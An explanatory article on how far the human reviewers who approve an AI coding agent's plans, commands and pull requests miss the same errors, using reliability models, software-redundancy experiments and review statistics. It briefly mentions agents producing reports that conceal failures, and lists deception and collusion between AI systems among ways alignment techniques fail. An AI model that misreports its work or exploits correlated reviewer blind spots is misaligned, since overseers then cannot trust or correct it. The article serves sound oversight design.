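# Independence of human reviewers in layered AI oversight

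## What is layered human oversight of AI, and when are its reviewers independent?

Layered human oversight of AI places several human checks between an AI system and the harm it could do, so that one check can catch what another misses. Software teams use it for coding agents, AI systems that read and change a company's code and run commands on its computers.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a script that deletes the accounts of customers who have left. The agent starts with a plan. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a mode that blocks edits until the developer approves the plan. It also has a Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. When the code is ready, the agent submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the project's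 shared code. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, two more approvals can follow. According to *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub's guide to its own coding agent, someone must by default click a button before GitHub runs the project's automated workflows on the agent's code, because those workflows may have access to secrets. If the project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, so another reviewer must approve the code before anyone can merge it into the shared code.

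That gives four approvals: the plan, the actions, the automated run and the merge. Each is a checkpoint, where a reviewer must approve, reject or correct something before work continues. A reviewer is a person who judges what an AI system has produced or proposes to do. A checkpoint is one kind of layer, which is any defence, human or technical, meant to stop an error before it does harm.

Suppose the agent interprets "customers who have left" as "customers who have not logged in for a year". Its script would delete customers who pay every month but rarely log in. The developer could notice the mistake in the plan or when the agent asks to run the script, and a colleague could notice it in the pull request. How much safer these three chances are than one depends on why a reviewer would miss the mistake.

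It also depends on who is reviewing. The same developer can answer the first three requests, so four checkpoints may involve only two people. Some checkpoints no longer need a person at all. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a second AI model checks the agent's actions instead of the developer, and that the software returns to asking the developer after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high, such as when the agent changes systems that run a live service. A month later GitHub gave administrators the option to count Copilot's approval towards the number a project requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull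 requests* (2026) describes the option as off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen files. An AI system in this role is an AI reviewer. A team that uses both features may have fewer human reviewers than its list of checkpoints suggests.

EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight as having at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The supervisor puts most weight on oversight while a system is running, because a person can then still step in before a decision takes effect. All four approvals in the coding workflow happen at that stage. The supervisor also warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. The usual response is to add a second or third person, an approach that rests on a much older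 idea.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Nuclear engineers call the idea defence in depth. It began as a set of physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) traces how it grew into a scheme of consecutive and independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before people or the environment came to harm. The agency uses five levels, which rely on measures as different as the choice of site, safety margins, automatic systems, operating procedures, the actions of operators and the company's safety culture.

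The levels were required to be independent from early on. The IAEA's 2006 safety principles, reproduced in lecture slides from ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste, aim for a plant where no single technical, human or organisational failure could lead to harm. They also require each level to be effective independently of the others. *Successive evolutions of the Defence in depth concept* (Poulat, 2013) repeats this requirement. The IAEA's 2024 report asks only for levels that are independent "to the extent reasonably practicable".

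Nuclear designers can back up an electric pump with a tank that drains by gravity, so that a power cut disables only the pump. The same principle applies to human reviewers, but it is harder to meet because their attention flags in much the same way and they often work from the same documents.

*Human error*, a paper for doctors by the psychologist James Reason (2000), gives the best-known picture of layered defence. It compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others are people, such as surgeons, pilots and control room operators, or procedures and administrative controls. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no damage. An accident happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

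The Swiss cheese model quickly became popular among safety specialists. One of them, Ronald Westrum, told a US advisory committee in April 2000 about a conference at which six speakers in a row showed Swiss cheese diagrams. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on how well the metaphor works, recounts this anecdote and gives a common reading of the model, in which the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. If the holes lined up only by chance, adding slices would be very effective, because holes in many slices would rarely line up at once.

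Reason traced the holes in the layers to two sources, active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the work. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, time pressure and alarms that nobody trusts, come from earlier decisions by designers, procedure writers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. Understaffing can open holes in several layers at once. Reason also observed that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances can provoke similar errors "regardless of the people involved". On that view, adding a new reviewer who works in the same circumstances helps less than one would hope.

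AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, lists several safeguards, or slices, against operating on the wrong side of the body. X-ray images follow conventions for marking left and right. The surgeon signs the correct site on the patient's skin when they first meet, and staff in the operating room check that mark against the medical record. These safeguards ordinarily look separate. But in an emergency, the surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room, a hurried technician may mislabel the film, the patient may be unconscious, and someone may sign the site in a rush or not at all. Haste can therefore defeat every safeguard at once. AHRQ adds that in health care the slices line up "distressingly commonly", more often than they would if their holes were independent.

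The entry shows how such a failure happens but gives no rates. The mechanism isn't specific to surgery, though. If a website goes down at two in the morning, the developer could rush through the agent's plan and its requests for permission, and a colleague could then rush through the pull request for the same reason.

### What independence means

Two reviewers are independent if learning that one missed an error does not change the chance that the other missed it. For example, a colleague who reviews a developer's scripts might have a miss rate of one in ten, meaning that the colleague overlooks one in ten of the real errors that come up for review. If the colleague's chance of overlooking an error is still one in ten when the developer has already missed it, the two are independent. If the chance is one in two, they are not, and the colleague's approval gives much less assurance than the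 overall miss rate would suggest. Layers have correlated failures when they miss the same errors more often than their separate miss rates would predict.

In everyday use "independent" often means something else. A company may call a review independent because a different person carried it out, or because the reviewer works for a different organisation, as an outside auditor does. Anyone can confirm either fact from a staff list or a contract. Whether two reviewers' errors are statistically unrelated is a fact about how they perform over many cases, and no staff list contains it. A two-line example shows how far apart these things can be:

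> Two engineers at different companies approve the deletion script after reading only the agent's summary, "removes customers who have left". The summary leaves out the one-year login rule, so both engineers miss the error.

The two engineers have different employers and may never have met, but if the first missed the error, the second almost certainly did too. The summary is a common cause, a single condition that makes several layers fail at once. Two engineers who sit side by side and share an employer and a manager would be more likely than this pair to catch the error if one read the summary and the other ran the script on a copy of the customer database.

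Using separate people or separate organisations still helps. One reviewer's tiredness does not make a second reviewer tired, and an outside firm does not answer to the manager who set the deadline. But each arrangement removes only some shared causes of error, and neither protects reviewers who rely on the same misleading summary. For any two reviewers, it is therefore useful to ask which conditions could mislead them both.

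*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will behave, states that defence in depth "is not simple duplication". It recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or mistaken belief does not defeat every layer. These conditions also apply well to human reviewers, who can differ in what they see, how they reason about it, and whose permission they need to say no. A second engineer who receives the same summary sees nothing new, but may reason differently or need a different person's permission. Independence is also a matter of degree. Two reviewers may be close to independent on one kind of error, such as a typing mistake in a command, but fail together on another, such as an ambiguous instruction.

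### How far AI developers rely on layers

AI developers have taken up both the idea and the vocabulary. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were adopting defence in depth because each safeguard has limits. Skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. The layers the report describes are, in order, training that discourages harmful behaviour, filters on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's capacity to resist harm and recover from it.

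By February 2026, several companies referred to defence in depth in their safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will test their models and limit the risks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The report illustrates the approach with a Swiss cheese diagram and with measures against infectious disease, such as vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which each fail sometimes but together cut the risk substantially. Its definition of defence in depth includes the phrase "layers of independent safeguards". Independence is therefore part of the definition, but whether any given set of safeguards is independent still has to be shown.

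Dung and Mai (2025) made this point in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They noted that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth against misuse of its models and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, but that stacking techniques adds no protection if they all fail under the same conditions. They compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods for keeping an AI system from causing harm, against seven conditions under which such techniques could fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. They knew of no earlier work devoted to the question. The analysis is theoretical and deals with ways of building and training AI systems, so its particular results have little bearing on human reviewers, but the argument about shared failure applies equally to people.

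Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that people cannot approve every action as AI agents carry out longer chains of them. In a companion report on agent risks, included in the Singapore Consensus statement of research priorities, they recommend human decisions at defined points, which organisations should choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's government framework, which they cite, calls for approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps, when an agent behaves unusually, and at boundaries that users set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, similarly asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

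A person who makes decisions at five points in a task instead of five hundred has time to look properly. Each decision also matters more, and so does anything that makes the reviewers at those points overlook the same error.

Researchers have studied layered human checking for much longer in aviation, medicine, forensic science and nuclear safety than in AI, and most of the evidence comes from those fields. It is relevant to three questions. How much protection does an organisation lose when the same person does several of the checks, or when separate reviewers share a weakness? How well do people supervise a machine that is usually right? What would an organisation have to change so that one reviewer missing a problem does not change the chance that the next reviewer misses it too?

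## How much protection is lost when reviewers fail together?

Suppose that a coding agent writes 1,000 faulty scripts, like the one that would delete paying customers. One reviewer checks the plan, a second checks the request to run the script, and a third checks the pull request. Each misses 10% of the faulty scripts they see. If the three reviewers are independent, 100 scripts get past the first, 10 of those get past the second, and 1 gets past the third, so together they miss only 0.1%.

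That arithmetic works only if the second reviewer does as well on the 100 errors that the first one missed as on the whole 1,000. The second reviewer may do worse, because those 100 probably include the most confusing scripts. In the worst case, all three reviewers miss the same 100, and the organisation gets no more protection from three reviewers than from one. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

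Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. There are several ways to calculate where, and they can give quite different answers for the same three people.

### Correlation between two reviewers

The simplest method adds a correlation coefficient, ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 0 when two reviewers are independent and 1 when they miss exactly the same errors. If p is the miss rate of each reviewer, the share of errors that both miss is

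p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the rate at which both reviewers would miss an error if they were independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the sum is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037. The two reviewers together miss 37 errors in 1,000, nearly four times the 10 that independent reviewers would miss. The second reviewer misses 10% of all errors but 37% of those the first reviewer missed.

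The formula for two reviewers doesn't extend to three. Suppose every pair among the three has a correlation of 0.3. The same 37 errors may get past every pair, in which case the third reviewer adds no protection. With the same correlations, it is also arithmetically possible that each pair misses a different 37 errors and none gets past all three. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) made a related objection to single correlation numbers, that the chance of failing together probably varies from case to case and one number hides that variation.

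### A common cause that defeats everyone

Engineers who calculate how often machines and their backups break down often use the beta-factor model, which splits each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause. The share with a common cause is β (beta). According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a reliability software manual, the model assumes that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs.

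A misleading summary can cause all the reviewers who read nothing else to miss the same error. Suppose each reviewer misses a tenth of errors (p = 0.1), and a fifth of those misses come from summaries that fool everyone (β = 0.2). Out of 1,000 errors, every reviewer then misses the same 20 (βp = 0.02), and each misses another 80 independently. Two reviewers together miss about 27 errors, three miss about 21, and ten miss 20. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the joint miss rate below βp. Making half of the misleading summaries accurate would let reviewers catch about 10 more errors, far more than adding a fourth reviewer would.

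The all-or-nothing assumption is pessimistic, because one of the three reviewers might open the code out of habit. Related models, such as the alpha-factor model, let a common cause disable only some of the components, but they require much more data because they need a separate estimate for each number of components that fail together.

### The dependence levels in THERP

Engineers designed the beta-factor model for equipment, but the nuclear industry also has a method made for people, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which grew out of work on nuclear weapons at Sandia National Laboratories. Swain and Guttmann described it in a handbook for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, and a draft appeared in 1980. THERP defines five levels of dependence between one task and the next. In the formulas below, N is the miss rate a reviewer would have if the checks were independent.

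| Level of dependence | Chance of missing after the previous reviewer missed | With N = 10% | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 0.5% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 3.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

At high dependence, for example, the first reviewer misses 10% of errors and each later reviewer misses 55% of the errors that reach them. About 3% of errors (0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55) get past all three, 30 times as many as with independent reviewers.

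In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) rewrote all five formulas as weighted averages of N and certain failure. The weight on certain failure is 5% at the low level, 14.3% at the moderate level and 50% at the high level. For two reviewers with equal miss rates, this weight equals ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 falls between THERP's moderate and high levels. THERP goes beyond the correlation formula when there is a third reviewer. Swain and Guttmann assumed that only the immediately preceding task affects the next one. They conceded that this was "not entirely valid" but thought the underlying error rates too uncertain to justify a finer model.

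An analyst has to choose the level of dependence by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advised that dependence rises when tasks are close together in space and time, when they serve related functions, and when the people have similar status, training and responsibilities. They recommended choosing the higher level when in doubt. They called zero dependence between a worker and a checker "most unusual", and considered complete dependence between two people unusual too, though less so.

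Their tax return example shows that dependence varies with the kind of error as well as with who checks. If a customer gives a tax firm a wrong but believable list of expenses, the firm has no way to notice, so dependence is complete. If the customer and the firm each prepare the return separately, their arithmetic mistakes are independent. If one person prepares the return and then adds up a column again in the same direction, the second attempt is highly dependent on the first. Adding in the other direction lowers the dependence, and waiting a day makes the arithmetic practically independent. But the person will probably read an ambiguous instruction on the form the same way the next day, so dependence stays high or complete, as it would for the instruction "customers who have left."

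The percentages have little technical basis. Swain and Guttmann first considered levels of roughly 25%, 50% and 75%, rejected them because the step from zero to low dependence was too large, and then chose values that gave believable results. They called these values interim, but analysts have used them for more than forty years. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for them. In the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, the analyst examines how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next task.

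Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from data, using errors that students made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of successive actions, the weights ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the researchers borrowed the basic error rate from another method. The participants were also carrying out a procedure, and nobody checked anyone else's work. The results give reason to distrust THERP's low levels, but the evidence is too weak to supply replacements.

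### Errors that are hard for everyone

In the models so far, reviewers are connected by a common cause or by the influence of one check on the next. Eckhardt and Lee, who were studying software for NASA, showed that people can fail together without any such connection, just because some cases are harder than others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered programs written separately to the same specification. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Applied to review, θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses error x, and the ordinary miss rate p is the average of θ over all errors. Assuming reviewers don't influence each other, the chance that two of them both miss a given error is θ². The share of all errors that both miss is the average of θ², which equals p² plus the variance of θ, a measure of how widely the difficulty of errors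 varies.

Suppose that reviewers miss 90% of errors only 2% of the time, because these are obvious, and miss the other 10% of errors 82% of the time. The overall miss rate is still 10%:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

Two reviewers, however, together miss 6.8% of errors, and three miss 5.5%:

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068

0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ = 0.055

So three reviewers together miss 55 errors in 1,000, when they would miss only 1 if their failures were independent. Almost all of the missed errors are hard ones. The first reviewer filters out the obvious errors, and the third catches only about 18% of those that get past the first two. It would take 24 such reviewers to bring the joint miss rate below 1 in 1,000.

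Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately chosen versions fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. Putting reviewers in separate offices or under separate employers cannot meet this condition, because it depends on the errors rather than the people. An organisation can still change how hard the errors are to see. If a better display of the script's effects halved the miss rate on hard errors, from 82% to 41%, the three reviewers would together miss 0.7% of all errors. Adding two more reviewers without changing the display would reduce the figure only to 3.7%.

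Protection also depends on how an organisation combines its reviewers' answers. Eckhardt and Lee analysed systems that go by majority vote, in which a wrong majority overrules a correct minority. With the same two kinds of error, three reviewers who vote miss 9.3%, barely better than one person, and five miss 9.6%. Adding voters makes the result worse because most people get the hard cases wrong. At a checkpoint where any one reviewer can stop the work, adding a reviewer never does harm in this model.

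The same reasoning applies to the AI system that produced the work. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) gives a formula for a builder and a checker. The chance that a flaw escapes is the builder's average rate of making flaws times the checker's average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two rates. The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss flaws in the same situations where the builder tends to make them. For example, an ambiguous request can mislead both the agent and the person who reviews its code. A miss rate measured on ordinary errors then understates how often the reviewer misses the agent's errors. Ghanem offers this as a conceptual model and reports no new experiment.

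Covariance can also be negative. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that people who use deliberately different methods can miss fewer errors together than they would if their misses were independent. For example, half of all errors might be visible in the code and half only when the script runs. One engineer reads the code and misses 2% of the first half and 18% of the second. The other runs the script on a copy of the database and misses 18% of the first half and 2% of the second. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss only 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, of errors, about a third of the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

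### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how much difficulty varies in practice. The question had become urgent because some engineers were relying on N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer compares the outputs or takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. The case for such systems rested on the belief that separate teams would rarely write programs that fail on the same input.

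Knight and Leveson tested that belief in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities a specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted 27 programs, each of which had passed 200 trial cases. They ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

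Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and a little over two would have been enough to reject independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

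Drawing programmers from separate universities did not help much. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both. Some faults were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent on paper but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. These findings fit the idea that difficulty lies largely in the task. However, the experiment studied people writing programs, not reviewing them, so it doesn't show how often two code reviewers overlook the same error.

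The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the student programmers had worked without proper development standards, that testing had been inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also argued that their own experiments had produced different results.

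In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as the critics'. Their average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though Kelly may have chosen harder tests. More importantly, none of the UCLA experiments had tested independence. The critics had counted identical faults, but programs can also fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. Similarly, two reviewers may miss the same error for different reasons, so comparing their explanations afterwards would not show whether they are independent.

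Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, and they chose which of their opponents' words to quote. The strongest evidence for their position is a later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. Its programmers used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and the researchers, who included Kelly, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Nobody had run a controlled comparison, so it remained unknown whether a much stricter process would reduce joint failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor differences in how programmers work would not reduce joint failures much.

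In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three programs greatly reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and groups of three that voted failed on about 40. With independent failures, the groups would have failed on only about 1.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found similar results. The agents all received the same specification, and 48 of the programs they wrote were accepted. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard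 or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought ambiguity had not caused the shared faults in their experiment.

### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

Most AI safeguards have no equivalent of a million test inputs, so Dung and Mai had to compare their seven alignment techniques and seven failure conditions by argument alone.

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system, or from a supervisor less capable than the model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

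The conditions they considered were:

- developers who will not accept the cost of safety
- abilities that become extreme or jump suddenly
- deception that emerges early in training
- collusion between AI systems
- "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general
- tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it
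- good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations

The three feedback techniques have nearly the same weaknesses. Feedback from AI systems and from weaker supervisors can fail under every condition except the first, and human feedback can fail under all of those except collusion. Since these techniques are cheap and fit how companies already train models, Dung and Mai consider it high-risk to rely on them alone. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI avoid most of the conditions but cost much more. Debate and representation engineering complement each other, and only the last condition in Dung and Mai's table clearly defeats both. That condition threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

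Each entry in the table is a judgement, and some are debatable even by Dung and Mai's own account. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and their lists incomplete, and they note that nobody knows whether debate works in practice. They left out monitoring and safety evaluations, the safeguards closest to human review. The table also contains no probabilities, so it cannot be used to calculate a joint miss rate.

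Their method is still useful for human checkpoints. An organisation could list its reviewers and the conditions that might affect them, such as a misleading summary or an outage at two in the morning, then mark which reviewers would fail under each condition. Dung and Mai also advise researchers to favour techniques that fail differently from the rest, often even when others are more reliable. This advice holds in the two-difficulty example, where two reviewers miss 6.8% of errors and a third of the same kind lowers this to 5.5%. A third reviewer who misses 30% of errors, but is equally likely to miss easy and hard ones, would lower it to 2.0%.

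### Choosing a model for human review

The table below collects the results for reviewers who each miss 10% of errors. The strength of dependence differs between rows, so the figures do not show which models are more pessimistic.

| Model | Main assumption | Two reviewers miss | Three reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | One reviewer's miss has no bearing on the next | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correlation, ρ = 0.3 | One number describes each pair | 3.7% | 0 to 3.7% |
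| Beta factor, β = 0.2 | A common cause defeats every reviewer | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| THERP, high dependence | Only the previous check affects the next | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Varying difficulty | Reviewers judge separately, but some errors are harder | 6.8% | 5.5% |

The choice of assumption matters most when an organisation is deciding whether to add a reviewer. Suppose two reviewers together miss 3.7% of errors. A third would cut that to 1.4% under THERP's assumption, but only to 3.3% if the shared misses have a common cause. The organisation therefore can't tell how much a third reviewer would help from the pair's failure rate alone.

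Eckhardt and Lee's model is the best starting point for reviewers who work separately and don't see each other's conclusions. It explains why they still miss the same errors, and it can treat the beta-factor model as a special case in which a few errors are so well hidden that everyone misses them. In this model, a misleading summary is another factor that makes an error hard to see. The drawback is that the model requires an estimate of how difficulty varies across errors, which an average miss rate does not provide.

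The model no longer fits when a reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the work, as is usual with a pull request. The second judgement may then depend on the first even when the error's difficulty is known. THERP allows for this influence, and its high dependence level is a sensible planning assumption when two similar people check the same material in quick succession. But its percentages are conventions, and an organisation with records of its own reviewers' misses should use those records instead, as Swain and Guttmann advised.

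In all these calculations, each reviewer's miss rate stays at 10% however many other people are checking. In practice, people may look less carefully when they know others will look too. This possibility is behind the political scientist Scott Sagan's calculation about redundancy and effort.

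## What happens when one person holds several checkpoints?

The calculations so far assumed a different reviewer at each checkpoint. In the coding workflow, though, one developer can hold all four if the project doesn't require anyone else to approve the merge. A diagram would still show four layers, but all of them would depend on what one person believes about the script.

One person often holds several checkpoints. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, compared how people reviewed agents' and humans' pull requests in 2,860 public GitHub projects. The table gives the average share of a project's merged pull requests.

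| People who took part in the review | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the person directing the agent took part in only about 25% of agents' pull requests, while someone other than the author took part in 48% of pull requests that people wrote. Across all projects combined, the share of agents' pull requests merged without any human review fell during the study, from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026. Independent review grew much more slowly, because the change came mostly from more pull requests getting some review and less from more people taking part.

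Merging follows a similar pattern. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. A colleague may still have read the code before it was merged. But according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), people left a recorded review on only about 16% of the agent pull requests in the same collection, although some may have inspected the code without commenting.

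These figures cover only activity on GitHub. They leave out the approval of plans and commands, which normally happens on the developer's own computer, where nobody else sees the request.

### How a shared reviewer links the checkpoints

Suppose the agent's plan states the one-year login rule. The developer has never worked on billing and assumes this is how the company identifies customers who have left. The agent then asks to try the script on a copy of the customer database, and later submits the script as a pull request. The next table shows what happens to the error at each checkpoint, first with this developer at every checkpoint and then with different people.

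| Checkpoint | One developer | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Accepts the login rule and approves | The developer accepts the login rule and approves |
| Trying the script | Sees that the command matches the plan and approves | A database engineer notices recent payments among the selected accounts and refuses |
| Automated run | Checks that the code will not leak secrets and approves | If the engineer missed the error, a security specialist checks for leaks and approves |
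| Merge | Sees that the code matches the plan and merges it | A colleague from billing reads the login rule and asks about customers who pay but rarely log in |

The lone developer may be quite careful. They check the agent's work against the plan twice, and it matches both times, but they never check the plan against the payment records.

The outcomes diverge at the second checkpoint, where someone who understands the payment records sees which accounts the script selects. Reviewing the automated run doesn't help in either case, because that reviewer is looking for a different kind of problem.

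Real developers often check even less than this one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The developers treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who does both exercises judgement only once, when reviewing the plan. If the agent wrote the code and the tests from the same mistaken rule, the tests will pass.

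A shared reviewer can link checkpoints through commitment to earlier decisions as well as through mistaken beliefs. To reject the pull request, the developer has to throw away finished work and admit to having approved the mistake earlier. A colleague who finds the same flaw can reject the pull request without admitting a mistake of their own.

The developer's circumstances also carry over from one checkpoint to the next. Someone who is tired or rushed when the plan arrives is probably still tired or rushed an hour later, and a long run of routine requests can bring on approval fatigue. They are also likely to rely on the same source of information throughout, such as the agent's summary of its progress. And they have the same reason to approve each time, because every rejection delays their own work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent is pursuing a goal of their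 own while also judging whether each step is accurate and safe.

An agent that misreports its work also has only one person to convince. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can produce reports that conceal failures. A developer who believes a false report of a successful trial will probably still believe it when deciding whether to merge. Separate reviewers may ask different questions, and one may ask to see the log.

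Bringing in a second person removes the commitment and often the mistaken belief, but not necessarily the other links.

### Fingerprint examiners who checked their own work

A second look by the same person is still worth something, because some mistakes are momentary lapses. Forensic scientists have measured how much. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had 72 examiners each re-judge 25 pairs of fingerprints they had judged about seven months earlier. Each pair had one print of the kind left at crime scenes and one from a known person. The examiners did not know they had seen the pairs before, and nobody had told them how they did the first time.

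Their main error was the wrong exclusion, which means deciding that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. On the first test, these examiners made it in 8.8% of comparisons of matching prints. The retest included 226 of their wrong exclusions, and they repeated 68 of them, or 30.1%. Ulery and colleagues estimated from the first test's answers that a different examiner would have made the same mistake about 19% of the time.

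The next table shows what this means for 1,000 comparisons of matching prints. The last row is a calculation for an imaginary examiner whose misses are independent.

| Who makes the second check | Share of wrong exclusions repeated | Wrong exclusions left per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 88 |
| The same examiner, seven months later | 30.1% | 27 |
| A different examiner | About 19% | 17 |
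| An independent examiner with the same miss rate | 8.8% | 8 |

The same examiner would catch 61 of the 88 errors and a different one would catch 71. Changing the examiner therefore helps, but a different examiner still repeats errors at more than twice the rate expected if the two checks were independent. The correlation coefficient from the previous section, ρ, is about 0.23 for the same examiner and 0.11 for a different one, which puts self-checking between THERP's moderate and high levels of dependence.

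Catching an error here means only that the examiner gave a different answer the second time. Of the 226 second answers, 47 were correct identifications of the prints as matching. In another 111, the examiner reached no conclusion, finding either the comparison inconclusive or the crime-scene print unusable. A laboratory can follow up such a disagreement. At a coding checkpoint, a developer usually has to approve or reject the work, and may approve it despite a vague doubt. If only correct identifications count, examiners who looked again fixed 21% of their wrong exclusions instead of 70%.

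Examiners also made new wrong exclusions on the retest, and their overall error rate did not change significantly, so replacing the first answer with the second would not have significantly improved accuracy. Looking again helps when a changed answer stops the work or leads somebody to investigate, as a rejection at a checkpoint does.

Much of the advantage of using a different examiner came from differences in skill. Some examiners made far more wrong exclusions than others, so a randomly chosen second examiner was likely to be better than the one who had made the mistake. An organisation therefore loses most when its least reliable reviewer holds several checkpoints. The organisation may not know who that reviewer is, and the reviewer may not know which decisions to revisit, since the examiners' own difficulty ratings did not predict which wrong exclusions they would repeat.

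The kind of error also matters. On the first test, examiners declared a false match only six times, each on a different pair. Four of those pairs came up again for the examiners who had got them wrong, and none repeated the mistake. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but they fit the idea that reviewers taking a second look tend to repeat habitual misjudgements but not rare slips.

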